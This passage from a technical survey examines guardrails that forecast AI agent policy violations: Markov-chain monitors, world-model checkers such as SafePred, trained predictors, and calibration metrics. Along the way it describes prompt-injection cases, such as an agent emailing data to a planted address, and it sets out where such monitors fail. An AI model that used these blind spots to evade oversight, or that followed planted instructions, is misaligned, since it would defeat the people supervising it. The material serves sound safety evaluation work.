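The table also suggests that the monitor's predictions depend mostly on the task type. With a single threshold between 5% and 56%, a monitor using these matrices would raise an alarm in every data-handling run, whatever the agent did, and in no administration or debugging run. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the proportions of task types and violations the same in the test set, so its 72 runs should include 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with a violation, and 20 communication runs, all with a violation. A rule that flagged all 40 would catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms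 in 34 safe runs, the same totals as the monitor's. This would also explain why adding the previous risk level to the chain left the test result unchanged. A better test would check whether the chain can tell safe runs from unsafe ones within a task type, and data handling is the only type with enough of both.

### Unlimited horizons

Some guardrails forecast whether a violation will ever happen, without a limit on the number of steps. For a chain with an absorbing state, the calculation starts from Q, the transition matrix without the row and column for VIOLATED. The fundamental matrix is

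N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. Its entry N_ij is the expected number of steps that a run starting in i spends in j before the violation. If R is the column of one-step probabilities of moving to VIOLATED, the probabilities of ever reaching it are B = NR. The sum of each row of N is the expected number of steps until the violation. The rounded SafetyDrift matrix gives:

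| Start | Steps in SAFE | Steps in MILD | Steps in ELEVATED | Steps in CRITICAL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| MILD | 0 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| ELEVATED | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| CRITICAL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Every entry of B is 1, so the chain predicts that a violation will eventually happen from any starting level. This is because VIOLATED is the only absorbing state and every other level has a route to it. From any level, the probability of a violation within the next two steps is at least 5.1%, so the probability of avoiding one shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Dhodapkar and Pishori present the result as a consequence of the rule that data exposure and tool escalation can never fall, but that rule is neither sufficient nor necessary. An agent whose exposure never fell could stay in SAFE forever, and a chain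 in which agents often returned from CRITICAL to SAFE would still end in a violation if it ran long enough.

The result matters little for real runs, which stop when the agent finishes. The average trace lasts 8.3 steps, well short of the 14.2 steps the chain takes on average to go from SAFE to a violation.

Adding a state for finished tasks would lower the forecast considerably. Suppose an agent in CRITICAL had a 7% chance of a violation and a 10% chance of finishing at each step, and otherwise stayed in CRITICAL. The probability of an eventual violation would be 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.10) = 41% instead of 100%. The five-step probability would fall from 30% to 25%, because some runs would finish before the fifth step. SafetyDrift's short-horizon forecasts therefore apply to runs that continue for the whole horizon, and they overstate the risk for an agent that is nearly done.

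The same issue affects ProbGuard, which normally computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. Smoothing gives every valid transition a positive probability, so if the designer's list of valid transitions includes a route from every state to the violation, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state, however careful the agent is. To avoid this, the list has to include a safe final state, such as a completed task, that the chain cannot leave.

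### Storing the results

ProbGuard uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the probability of staying safe. In the household tests, this took 430 ms per decision on average. Identifying the abstract state took 0.07 ms, and reading and writing data took 0.6 ms.

Wang and colleagues do not update the chain during a run, so the probability of a violation from a given state stays the same throughout. They compute the probabilities for all states in advance and look them up, which cuts the delay to 5–8 ms for small chains, 13 ms for 8 states, 28 ms for 16 and less than 50 ms for 32. In the driving tests, monitoring took about 101 ms, and slightly longer when the chain included the automaton for deadlines. That is too slow to run at every step of a driving controller that acts every 100 ms, so they suggest checking once every ten control cycles.

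Dhodapkar and Pishori report that the complete check takes less than 0.001 ms, compared with 588 ms for a language model that judges each step. The lower figure can only apply to steps that fixed rules classify, because the monitor asks a language model to identify the state for the other 15%. If each of those calls also takes 588 ms, the average delay is about 88 ms per step.

### How many traces are enough

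Wang and colleagues provide a guarantee for ProbGuard based on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that relates the size of a sample to the accuracy of what a program learns from it. Let p be the true probability that a run obeys the rule and p̂ the probability computed from the learned chain. The chain is PAC-correct if

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over the random sampling of traces. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the values used in the paper's analysis, the sampled traces have at least a 95% chance of producing a chain whose estimated probability of a violation is within ten percentage points of the true value.

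Ten percentage points is a wide margin for a guardrail. In the stove example, the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86. Even with enough traces to meet that margin, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, so we couldn't tell whether it was below the minimum of 0.9.

The proof has two stages. The first shows that, with enough visits to each state, every estimated transition probability is close to its true value. The second limits how far these small errors can change the answer to a question about the whole run. The conditioning number B measures this amplification:

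|p̂ − p| ≤ B × (largest error in any transition probability)

Amplification is strongest in chains that stay in one state for a long time. Suppose a state has two exits, one to a violation and one to a safe finish, each with the same probability per step. Half of all runs from that state end in a violation, however small this probability is. Now suppose the learned chain makes the violation exit too likely by 0.001:

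| True probability of each exit per step | True violation probability | Learned violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 52.4% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 91.7% |

The number of visits that each state needs grows with the square of B. In a slightly simplified form that is always sufficient, the condition that Wang and colleagues give is

n_i ≥ (1.1 B)² × ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

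where m is the number of states. A chain with six states and B = 1 needs about 330 visits to each of them, and with B = 10 it needs about 33,000.

Wang and colleagues calculated how many traces are needed for two guarantees. The stronger guarantee covers every rule expressible in their logic simultaneously and requires smoothing. The weaker one covers only the probability of reaching the violation and uses unsmoothed frequencies.

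| Domain and guarantee | Conditioning number | Traces needed | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, stronger guarantee | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Driving, stronger guarantee | 10 million to 100 million | Impractically many | 30 per scenario |
| Driving, weaker guarantee | Not used | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

The upper figure for household tasks is probably too low. With B = 481, even the exact form of the condition requires at least 15 million visits to every state. With 100,000 traces, each trace would have to visit every state at least 150 times on average, which is implausible for such short tasks.

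The smallest figure in the table, 185, is also the number of runs needed to estimate any single proportion to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. A designer could therefore use 185 runs to measure the overall violation rate directly, without a Markov chain. With 30 runs, the inequality guarantees only an error of at most 25 percentage points at the same confidence. The theorem behind the weaker guarantee also concerns risk counted from the start of a run, so it does not by itself cover forecasts from a later state.

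So none of the chains that Wang and colleagues tested has the guarantee. Their algorithm is supposed to collect traces until the condition holds, but in the experiments they stopped at 30, as they acknowledge. They wanted to test whether warnings are useful with a realistic amount of data, which is a reasonable aim. But a successful warning shows only that the forecast crossed the threshold in time, which could happen even if the stated probability were well off.

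Dhodapkar and Pishori measured how well chains trained on different numbers of traces predict the next risk level. Accuracy rose from 65.6% with 35 traces to 72.3% with 178, then levelled off at about 74%. They conclude that roughly 200 traces are enough for the five-level matrix, which is some reason to doubt a chain learned from only 30 traces. However, the probability of a rare transition to a violation can remain badly estimated long after overall accuracy has stopped improving.

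### What the guarantee leaves out

The PAC guarantee covers the difference between the learned chain and a true Markov chain over the same abstract states, but not errors caused by the abstraction itself. With a million traces from the same mixture of tasks, SafetyDrift's pooled forecast from MILD would have a tiny sampling error, but it would still be close to 46% for both communication and administration tasks, which is wrong for both.

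The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of situations in the recorded traces. If half of the training runs involve cooking but only a twentieth of real requests do, the learned probabilities describe the training mixture. ProbGuard's algorithm samples the agent's inputs uniformly by default, but a designer who knows how often each situation arises in practice can sample them at those rates.

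A further assumption is that the guardrail identifies the current state correctly. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute upper limits for fallible detectors that hold even when the detectors' errors are correlated, for example because two detectors miss the same kind of personal data.

### Learning while the agent works

A chain learned in advance becomes outdated when the agent's prompts, tools or underlying language model change. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the learned model while the agent runs. Developers first define the states, actions and questions of interest in a configuration file. AgentGuard then records each transition as it happens, updates the observed frequencies and periodically runs Storm, another probabilistic model checker, on the resulting model. If an answer crosses a limit, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

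AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain, so the probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends on both the current state s and the action a that the agent chooses. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The states are stages of the work, such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, and the actions are calls to the tools. From the learned model, AgentGuard can compute the probability that the agent will succeed or the expected number of cycles until it finishes. A very high expected number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop.

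A decision process leaves the choice of actions open, so it gives a range of probabilities instead of a single forecast. P_max is the probability of an outcome if the agent always chooses the actions that make it most likely, and P_min is the probability if it always chooses those that make it least likely. Suppose an agent has read customer records and can either email the raw file, which leaks data 90% of the time, or ask for permission, which never leaks data. Then P_max for a leak is 0.9 and P_min is 0. If this agent emails the file in 80% of such situations, the actual probability of a leak is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

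TriCEGAR, the successor to AgentGuard by Koohestani and colleagues, can warn when P_min for failure exceeds a threshold. In the example it would give no warning, because a safe choice exists, even though the agent seldom makes it. Koohestani and colleagues describe both P_min and P_max as conservative risk indicators, but for failure only P_max is conservative. An alarm based on P_max would go off whenever a dangerous action was available, even if the agent never took it. A Markov chain avoids this problem by averaging over the agent's observed choices.

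Even with updated frequencies, the forecast takes time to reflect a change in the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent has left a state 900 times, moving to a violation 9 times, and a new prompt then raises its true violation rate from that state from 1% to 10%. After another 100 visits with 10 violations, the estimate is only 19/1,000, or 1.9%. Giving more weight to recent steps would speed this up but make the estimates noisier. Koohestani mentions algorithms for changing environments but describes AgentGuard's own estimates as based on observed frequencies.

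Early forecasts are unreliable because few transitions are available. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge this instability in TriCEGAR but don't smooth the estimates, so any transition that has not yet occurred gets a probability of zero. A violation forecast built this way would show no risk until the first violation. They chose plain frequencies partly because TriCEGAR is also used to detect unusual runs. It multiplies the probabilities of all transitions in the run so far and raises a warning if the product is far below that of earlier runs of the same length.

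The TriCEGAR paper tests this on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 with artificial anomalies. The method detected traces with an abnormal length or an abnormal ratio of reads to writes, but it also raised many false alarms about the ratio. An unusual run is not necessarily dangerous, and such a check would classify a violation as normal if the agent committed it regularly.

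The evidence for learning the chain while the agent runs is otherwise limited to demonstrations. Koohestani shows that AgentGuard can be attached to RepairAgent but does not measure whether AgentGuard's probabilities are accurate or whether its alerts prevent failures. Rechecking the whole model after updates can also become slow for complex agents. Storing the answers, as ProbGuard does, would not help because each update to the frequencies can change them.

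## Predicting violations with language models and trained networks

A Markov chain can forecast only from what its states record, so SafetyDrift's chain gives the same forecast for a working file full of customers' names as for a clean summary. A language model can read the text, and it needs no hand-made states or recorded runs, so a designer can use it with a new agent immediately. A trained network needs labelled runs, but it learns from them which features of a run matter.

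With either method, the designer loses the ability to check how a probability was derived. A Markov chain's forecast of 30% is calculated from transition counts, so anyone who doubts it can inspect the counts or collect more runs. There is no such calculation to check when a language model writes "30%" or "high risk".

Most of these systems also describe and judge a single continuation, whereas a violation forecast is defined as a sum over all possible continuations, weighted by their probability. Suppose that after reading customer records, an agent emails the raw file 20% of the time and removes the names first the other 80%. The most likely continuation is harmless, so a model that predicts it correctly finds no violation. A more cautious model that describes the worst plausible continuation finds a violation every time. Neither result gives the guardrail the actual risk of 20%.

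### How SafePred scores an action

SafePred, the guardrail by Chen and colleagues, protects computer-using agents, which operate a desktop or a browser by clicking and typing. Before the run, a language model reads the relevant safety documents, extracts their prohibitions and merges those that overlap. SafePred adds a general rule against actions that are irrelevant to the task, off track or counterproductive. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues took the other rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

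Each time the agent proposes an action, a language model serving as the world model writes two predictions of the action's effects in words. Its prompt contains the current screen as structured text, the proposed action, the user's task, the rules, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan. The short-term prediction describes what will change on the screen. The long-term prediction describes whether the action will help or stall progress on the rest of the task, create an obstacle that may be impossible to undo, or lead away from the goal.

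The long-term prediction does not cover a set number of steps. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate a series of future screens, because such simulations become less accurate as they continue and an attacker could interfere at any later point.

Next, the world model compares its predictions with the rules and lists those that the action would break, with an explanation for each. The prompt specifies that hostile text on the screen is not a violation in itself, and that a violation occurs only if the agent acts on it. A fixed function φ then turns the list of broken rules V into a score:

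r = φ(V)

Chen and colleagues describe r as the overall severity of the predicted risk. They publish four cases in detail, all with a threshold of 0.7:

| Rejected action | Rule broken | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Email the task instructions to an address planted in a document | Prompt injection, goal alignment | 0.8 |
| Repeat a click that has already failed several times | Goal alignment | 0.8 |
| Run a script and type "password" at the administrator prompt | Arbitrary decisions | 0.8 |
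| Fix insecure code in a way that breaks the program | Goal alignment | 0.8 |

In each case the corrected action scored 0.0, so any threshold from 0 up to just below 0.8 would have produced the same decisions. The score is therefore not the probability of a violation. It is also a crude measure of severity, since a pointless click scores the same as sending information to a stranger. The general rule covers unproductive actions, so much of what SafePred counts as a violation is poor work.

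If any proposed action scores at or below the threshold, the agent chooses among those that do. Otherwise, SafePred adds the explanation and a suggested alternative to the agent's prompt, and the agent revises its plan and tries again. In the password case, the world model predicted that the agent would type the literal word "password". After the feedback, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user. The number of attempts is limited, but the published algorithm does not specify what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

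### SafePred's results by type of risk

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, and they classed 44 of them as carrying long-term risks, such as weak file permissions or insecure code. WASP consists of web tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in content the agent will read. They classed all of these as short-term risks.

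| Guardrail | Long-term OS-Harm: compliance | Long-term OS-Harm: task success | WASP: compliance | WASP: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 22.7% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Generic safety prompt | 100% | 2.3% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.2% | 6.8% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 100% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for long-term risks, but the unguarded agent already complied with the rules in 41 of the 44 tasks that tested these risks. SafePred prevented the other three violations, as did a generic safety prompt that involves no prediction. However, the agent completed only 2.3% of the tasks with the prompt, compared with a reported 35.0% with SafePred.

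The 35.0% is probably an error. No whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage, and it equals SafePred's success rate on OS-Harm as a whole. Subtracting the short-term successes from the total leaves 11 of 44 tasks, or 25.0%. That is still ten more tasks than the agent completed with the safety prompt, but only one more than it completed without a guardrail.

The large safety gain, from 54.8% to 97.6%, came on WASP, where the evidence of an attack is often already on the screen when the agent is about to obey it. A guardrail can then stop the attack without a forecast. HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current action, achieved 38.1 points of that 42.8-point gain. When Chen and colleagues asked guardrails to label individual recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

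Removing the long-term prediction tests foresight more directly. Without it, compliance on the long-term tasks fell back to about 93% and task success to 22.7%, the same levels as without a guardrail. But there were only 44 tasks, so with the corrected success rate these drops amount to three more violations and one fewer completed task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

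SafePred also roughly tripled the average running time on OS-Harm and raised the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 predictions by larger models. It reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm, compared with 87% for the unguarded agent and 99% for the full system. The training predictions came from OS-Harm, so this result may overstate how well the small model would do on new tasks.

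### Looking ahead at tools and phone screens

*SafeMCP* (2026) also uses a language model to reason about an action's consequences, with the aim of regulating the power an agent acquires. It is named after the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Its evaluation includes a simulated test called PowerSeeking Bench. Forecasting is well suited to power because an extra permission usually does no harm when the agent obtains it and becomes dangerous only through later use. Like SafePred, SafeMCP requires additional language-model reasoning to look ahead.

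*SeerGuard* (2026) covers agents that operate phone apps through the screen. It first screens the user's instruction, which can stop an openly harmful request before the agent starts. Since an ordinary request can still lead to a harmful step, it then predicts the consequences of each action and assesses their risk before the agent acts. Earlier world models for such agents predicted the next screen, in words or as an image, mainly to help the agent finish its task, whereas SeerGuard uses its predictions to decide whether to intervene.

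### Training a model to anticipate and judge

A language model that has never trained on the outcomes of agents' runs can predict them only from general knowledge. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training a model on many examples of these outcomes. The resulting guardrail, VANGUARD, is based on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model.

The examples are simulated. One group of language models generates tasks, tools and, for some tasks, an attack. Another model acts as the agent, and a simulator generates the tools' responses, so no real harm occurs. A reviewer keeps only runs that are complete and show the intended kind of risk. The risks can come from a malicious user, hostile content in the environment, or the agent's own mistakes, such as acting on a false assumption.

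Xiong and colleagues then split the runs at important decision points. For each prefix, GPT-5.5 summarised the rest of the run and assigned a label:

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The task can proceed without harm | 34,100 |
| Potentially unsafe | There is a real risk, but no explicit harmful intent | 22,415 |
| Unsafe | The prefix gives enough evidence that harm will follow | 18,665 |

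During training, the model performs two tasks, called anticipation and adjudication. For anticipation, it reads a prefix and writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next. For adjudication, it reads the prefix and that summary and chooses a label. The model writes eight summaries for each prefix and makes eight judgements based on each summary.

Each judgement earns a reward of up to 1, with 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the correct format. The reward for a summary is

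reward = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × usefulness

where similarity measures how well the summary agrees with what really followed, and usefulness is the average reward of the eight judgements based on it. Suppose one summary has a similarity of 0.8 but leads to only four correct labels out of eight. If all the judgements have the right format, its usefulness is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, and its reward is 0.675. A second summary has a similarity of only 0.6 but leads to eight correct labels, so its reward is 0.8. Training favours the second summary, because it contains what the judge needs to know even though it is a less faithful account of the future.

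VANGUARD outputs one of the three labels, not a probability. "Potentially unsafe" covers everything between "will not" and "will", so a run with a 5% risk and one with a 70% risk can get the same label. In the tests, VANGUARD stopped the agent only when the label was "unsafe".

The labels also come from runs of a different agent than the one VANGUARD protects, which is a problem for estimating probabilities. The simulated agent ran on an "uncensored" language model, which probably complies with harmful requests more readily than an ordinary one. A prefix that usually led to harm in training might lead the protected agent to refuse. Using such runs is a sensible way to collect many examples of harm, but the frequency of harm among them is a poor guide to its frequency in use.

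Xiong and colleagues tested VANGUARD with an agent based on Qwen3-32B. The table shows how often attacks succeeded or the agent otherwise reached an unsafe result:

| Benchmark | No guardrail | Qwen3-8B without the training | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

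The agent succeeded on 68.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks both with VANGUARD and without a guardrail, compared with 58.8% with the untrained Qwen3-8B as the guard. The training helped most on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice risks while planning long tasks. Some of this gain may come from similarity between the training and test data, because Xiong and colleagues based their categories of agent mistakes partly on the LPS-Bench and Agent-SafetyBench papers.

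They also measured how much the anticipation contributes, using AgentDojo, AgentLAB and LPS-Bench:

| Version | Average rate of unsafe results | Success on AgentDojo's harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| VANGUARD | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| No anticipation task in training | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| No predicted summary before judging | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Summary of the true future | 5.2% | 68.0% |

The model that never learned to anticipate allowed about twice as many unsafe results and also stopped more harmless work. The version without a predicted summary is a less fair comparison, since VANGUARD learned to judge with a summary and may do badly without one for that reason alone. Giving VANGUARD the true future brought only a modest further improvement, so wrong predictions don't cause most of its remaining failures. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested each version only once, so it is unclear how much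 these figures would vary between training runs.

Forecasts from early in a run were much weaker. When VANGUARD was given only the first quarter of each run, 49.8% of results on LPS-Bench were unsafe, compared with 27.9% when it was given half and 7.5% when it was given the whole run. Qwen3Guard, a reactive model, did better with the first quarter, at 33.2%. On AgentDojo, access to the first quarter reduced successful attacks only from 16.6% to 14.1%, probably because many of the planted instructions had not yet appeared.

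### A small network with a running risk state

DreamGuard avoids the delay of writing a summary and a judgement before every action. Its recurrent network updates a fixed-size state at each step without reprocessing the whole trace. A language model, Qwen3-4B, converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into vectors. The network combines the observation with its state from earlier steps, adds the proposed action, and predicts the resulting state. It uses this predicted state to compute a hazard score for the proposed action itself and a prefix-risk score for harm in the next few steps.

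DreamGuard's developers trained the network in two stages, both on the traces that Dhodapkar and Pishori collected for SafetyDrift. In the first stage, it learned to predict the vector of the next observation, without using any safety labels. In the second, it learned the two scores from labels that mark the first hazardous action in each run. As *DreamGuard* defines it, the target for the prefix-risk score d steps before that action is

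target = exp(−(d − 1)/1.5) for d = 1, 2 or 3

| Steps until the hazardous action | Target |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 or more, or no hazard in the run | 0 |

These targets measure how close a hazard is rather than how often one occurs, so even a perfectly trained DreamGuard would not output a violation probability. The network's training loss is lowest when its score equals the average target over all runs that look the same so far. Suppose half of the runs with a certain prefix reach a hazard in exactly three steps, and the other half never do. The probability of a violation within three steps is 50%, but the best score is 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13. If every run reached a hazard in exactly four steps, the best score would be 0.

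At each step, DreamGuard combines the hazard score with two running averages of the prefix-risk score, using a rule called noisy-or:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

where the p's are the three signals and the w's are their weights. The rule treats the signals as independent sources of danger. With weights of 1, three signals of 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. But two of the signals are averages of the same recent scores, so the rule can count the same evidence twice. This does not prevent S from ranking risky runs above safe ones, which is all that a guardrail with a suitably chosen threshold needs.

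On SafetyDrift's test runs, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, so a run it flagged was less likely to be unsafe than one it didn't. SafetyDrift's labels count redacted emails as violations, so some of SafePred's misses may be correct decisions about those emails. DreamGuard took about 27 ms per check, and SafePred took 7.7 seconds.

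DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs, on average 3.6 steps early. The best competitors, GuardAgent and a monitor called TRACES, did so in 87.1%. These percentages may not refer to the same runs, because 96.3% matches 26 out of 27 runs, while 87.1% matches 27 out of 31 and isn't possible with 27 runs.

The comparison omits SafetyDrift's own Markov chain, so it does not show whether a trained network predicts these violations better than a simple table of counts. DreamGuard's two scores use the task description, so the network could do well on this data set by learning that communication tasks end in a labelled violation. This would also explain why the warnings come so early.

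On three other benchmarks, where most hazards are immediate, DreamGuard flagged between 74% and 77% of the unsafe runs. On one of these, ASSE-Security, removing the prefix-risk score increased the share of unsafe runs flagged from 77.2% to 83.4%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 9.8% to 24.9%, and DreamGuard intervened before the hazard in 25.8% of unsafe runs instead of 34.8%. Without the hazard score, it flagged only 37.5% of the unsafe runs. On this benchmark, detection depends mostly on judging the current action, and the forecast mainly helps to avoid false alarms and to intervene earlier.

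### Counting violations in sampled continuations

A designer who wants a probability from a language model can let the agent continue from the current prefix many times and count how often a violation follows. If N independent continuations include k violations, the estimate is k/N. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the true probability. This method approximates the full sum over continuations, because likely continuations appear often among the samples and unlikely ones seldom.

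| True probability | 20 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 points | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 6.7 points | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 11.2 points | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |

If the true probability is 10%, an estimate from 20 samples will often fall between 3% and 17%. This noise matters more when the check is repeated. Suppose a guardrail intervenes when the estimate exceeds 20%, and the true probability stays at 10% for ten steps. A single check triggers an intervention about 4% of the time, but ten checks with fresh samples have a 36% chance of triggering at least one.

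Sampling is harder for agents than for text because an agent's actions have real effects. A forecaster can't send 20 real emails to see how many leak data, so the continuations have to run in a copy of the environment or in a simulator. If the simulator responds differently from the real environment, the estimate will have an error that the standard error does not include. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. With eight steps left in a run, 20 continuations require 160 simulated steps for one forecast.

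Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these difficulties by forecasting unsafe text. Their paper, *ProbGuard: Calibrated Safety Risk Estimation from LLM Output Distributions*, has the same main title as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues' paper on their Markov-chain monitor, but the systems are unrelated. Huang and Yao's system reads the beginning of a chatbot's answer and estimates the probability that the complete answer will be unsafe. The chatbot uses no tools, so sampling the rest of the answer has no side effects.

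To create training data, Huang, Yao and colleagues cut off a chatbot's answers after 5 to 15 tokens and had the chatbot complete each one 16 times. A separate model, CalibEval, judged whether each completed answer was unsafe. They then trained a network to predict the share of completions judged unsafe for each partial answer, using the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens at each position, weighted by their probabilities. Once trained, the network needs no new samples to make its estimate.

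They also measured how much the number of samples matters, by comparing smaller samples with estimates from 128 continuations:

| Samples | Typical difference | Prefixes whose safe or unsafe verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 points | 5.6% |
| 16 | 7.1 points | 3.6% |
| 32 | 4.6 points | 2.8% |
| 64 | 2.5 points | 0.8% |

The 128-sample estimates also have errors. The differences shrink as expected if the smaller samples were subsets of the 128. If they were, the typical error relative to the true probability is about 7.5 points with 16 samples and 2.7 points with 128.

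More samples would not correct mistakes by the judge. On a test set with known labels, CalibEval recognised 94.4% of unsafe answers but also judged 5.8% of safe answers unsafe. If the true probability is 10% and these error rates apply, the expected share is

0.10 × 0.944 + 0.90 × 0.058 = 14.7%

however many continuations it judges. For a prefix that never leads to an unsafe answer, the expected share is 5.8%. This bias matters most for rare violations, where the judge's false positives can outnumber the real cases.

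After ten tokens of an answer by Qwen3-8B, the network's estimates had a mean squared difference of 0.014 from the sampled shares on one set of prompts, or typically about 12 percentage points. Some of that is sampling noise in the shares. A language model asked to state the risk as a number was far less accurate, with a mean squared difference of 0.15 on the same prompts and 0.30 on another set. Always answering "50%" would give at most 0.25, so the stated numbers on the second set were less accurate than a constant guess. The comparison favours the network, which learned from the same judge, CalibEval, that produced the shares. Separate calibration tests are needed to check whether such estimates match the frequency of real outcomes.

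Huang, Yao and colleagues also used the network to stop answers early. Six methods of tricking Qwen3-8B into answering harmful requests succeeded in 53.8% of cases without a defence and in 0.8% when the network could stop the answer after ten tokens. This forecast is easier than most that an agent's guardrail has to make, because the opening words of an answer often show whether the chatbot is refusing or complying. All the requests in this test were harmful, so the test can't measure the false alarm rate on harmless ones.

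Their choice of training target could still be useful for agents. Each sampled share is noisy but, apart from the judge's bias, right on average, so a network that minimises its training loss learns the underlying probability rather than the noise. This would remain true with a single continuation per prefix, which a recorded agent run already provides without a simulator. If each prefix were labelled by whether a violation followed within h steps, a network trained on enough such runs would estimate the violation probability directly. PrefixGuard is trained on recorded outcomes in this way, but its outcomes are task failures. VANGUARD is trained on another model's judgement of each prefix, and DreamGuard's prefix-risk score is trained on the distance to the hazard, so neither is trained to predict a violation probability.

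## Checking whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if violations happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the prefixes that receive a 30% forecast should lead to a violation within the horizon. Checking this requires many forecasts and their outcomes. The invented example below has one forecast from each of 100 runs.

| Forecast | Runs | Runs with a violation | Observed frequency |
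|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The 5% forecasts are accurate, the 30% forecasts are too low and the 80% forecasts are too high.

### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |f_g − o_g|

Here n_g is the number of forecasts in group g, N is the total number, f_g is the average forecast in the group and o_g is the observed frequency. The example gives

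0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08

or eight percentage points. Real forecasters produce many different values, so analysts sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the result depends on the bins. If a single bin held all 100 forecasts in the example, its average forecast and its observed frequency would both be 25%, and the ECE would be zero because the errors cancel. Very narrow bins contain few forecasts each, so chance alone produces large gaps.

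The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and the example scores 0.1425. If all forecasts in a group are equal, the score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration = Σ (n_g / N) × (f_g − o_g)²
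- resolution = Σ (n_g / N) × (o_g − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

where ō is the base rate, the share of all runs that contain a violation. The calibration term is a penalty for wrong probabilities. Resolution is a credit for separating risky runs from safe ones, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The table compares the example with two other forecasters on the same 100 runs.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
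|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.0160 | 0.0610 | 0.1875 | 0.1425 |
| The example, corrected to 5%, 50% and 60% | 0 | 0.0610 | 0.1875 | 0.1265 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

A forecaster that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for a guardrail. Every run gets the same probability, so any threshold would stop either all runs or none.

When violations are rare, a low Brier score is easy to get. If 1% of runs contain a violation, a forecaster that always predicts 0% scores 0.01. The score is informative only when compared with the uncertainty term, which is 0.0099 here.

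Forecasts from the same run are scored against the same later events, so 72 runs of eight steps each give 576 forecasts but only 72 independent pieces of evidence. The outcome recorded for each forecast must also include only violations within its horizon. If an agent violates the policy at step nine, the outcome for a five-step forecast made at step two should be "no violation".

### ProbGuard's claim

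Detection and false alarm rates do not measure calibration. Halving every forecast and the threshold would change the probabilities but not the alarms the guardrail raises, so both rates would stay the same.

Wang and colleagues describe ProbGuard's probabilities as "well-calibrated". Their example is a left turn in a driving simulator. For a car moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, the learned chain gives a collision risk of 47.15% if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, and 56.78% if a vehicle with priority is ahead. Apollo, the system driving the car, combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model.

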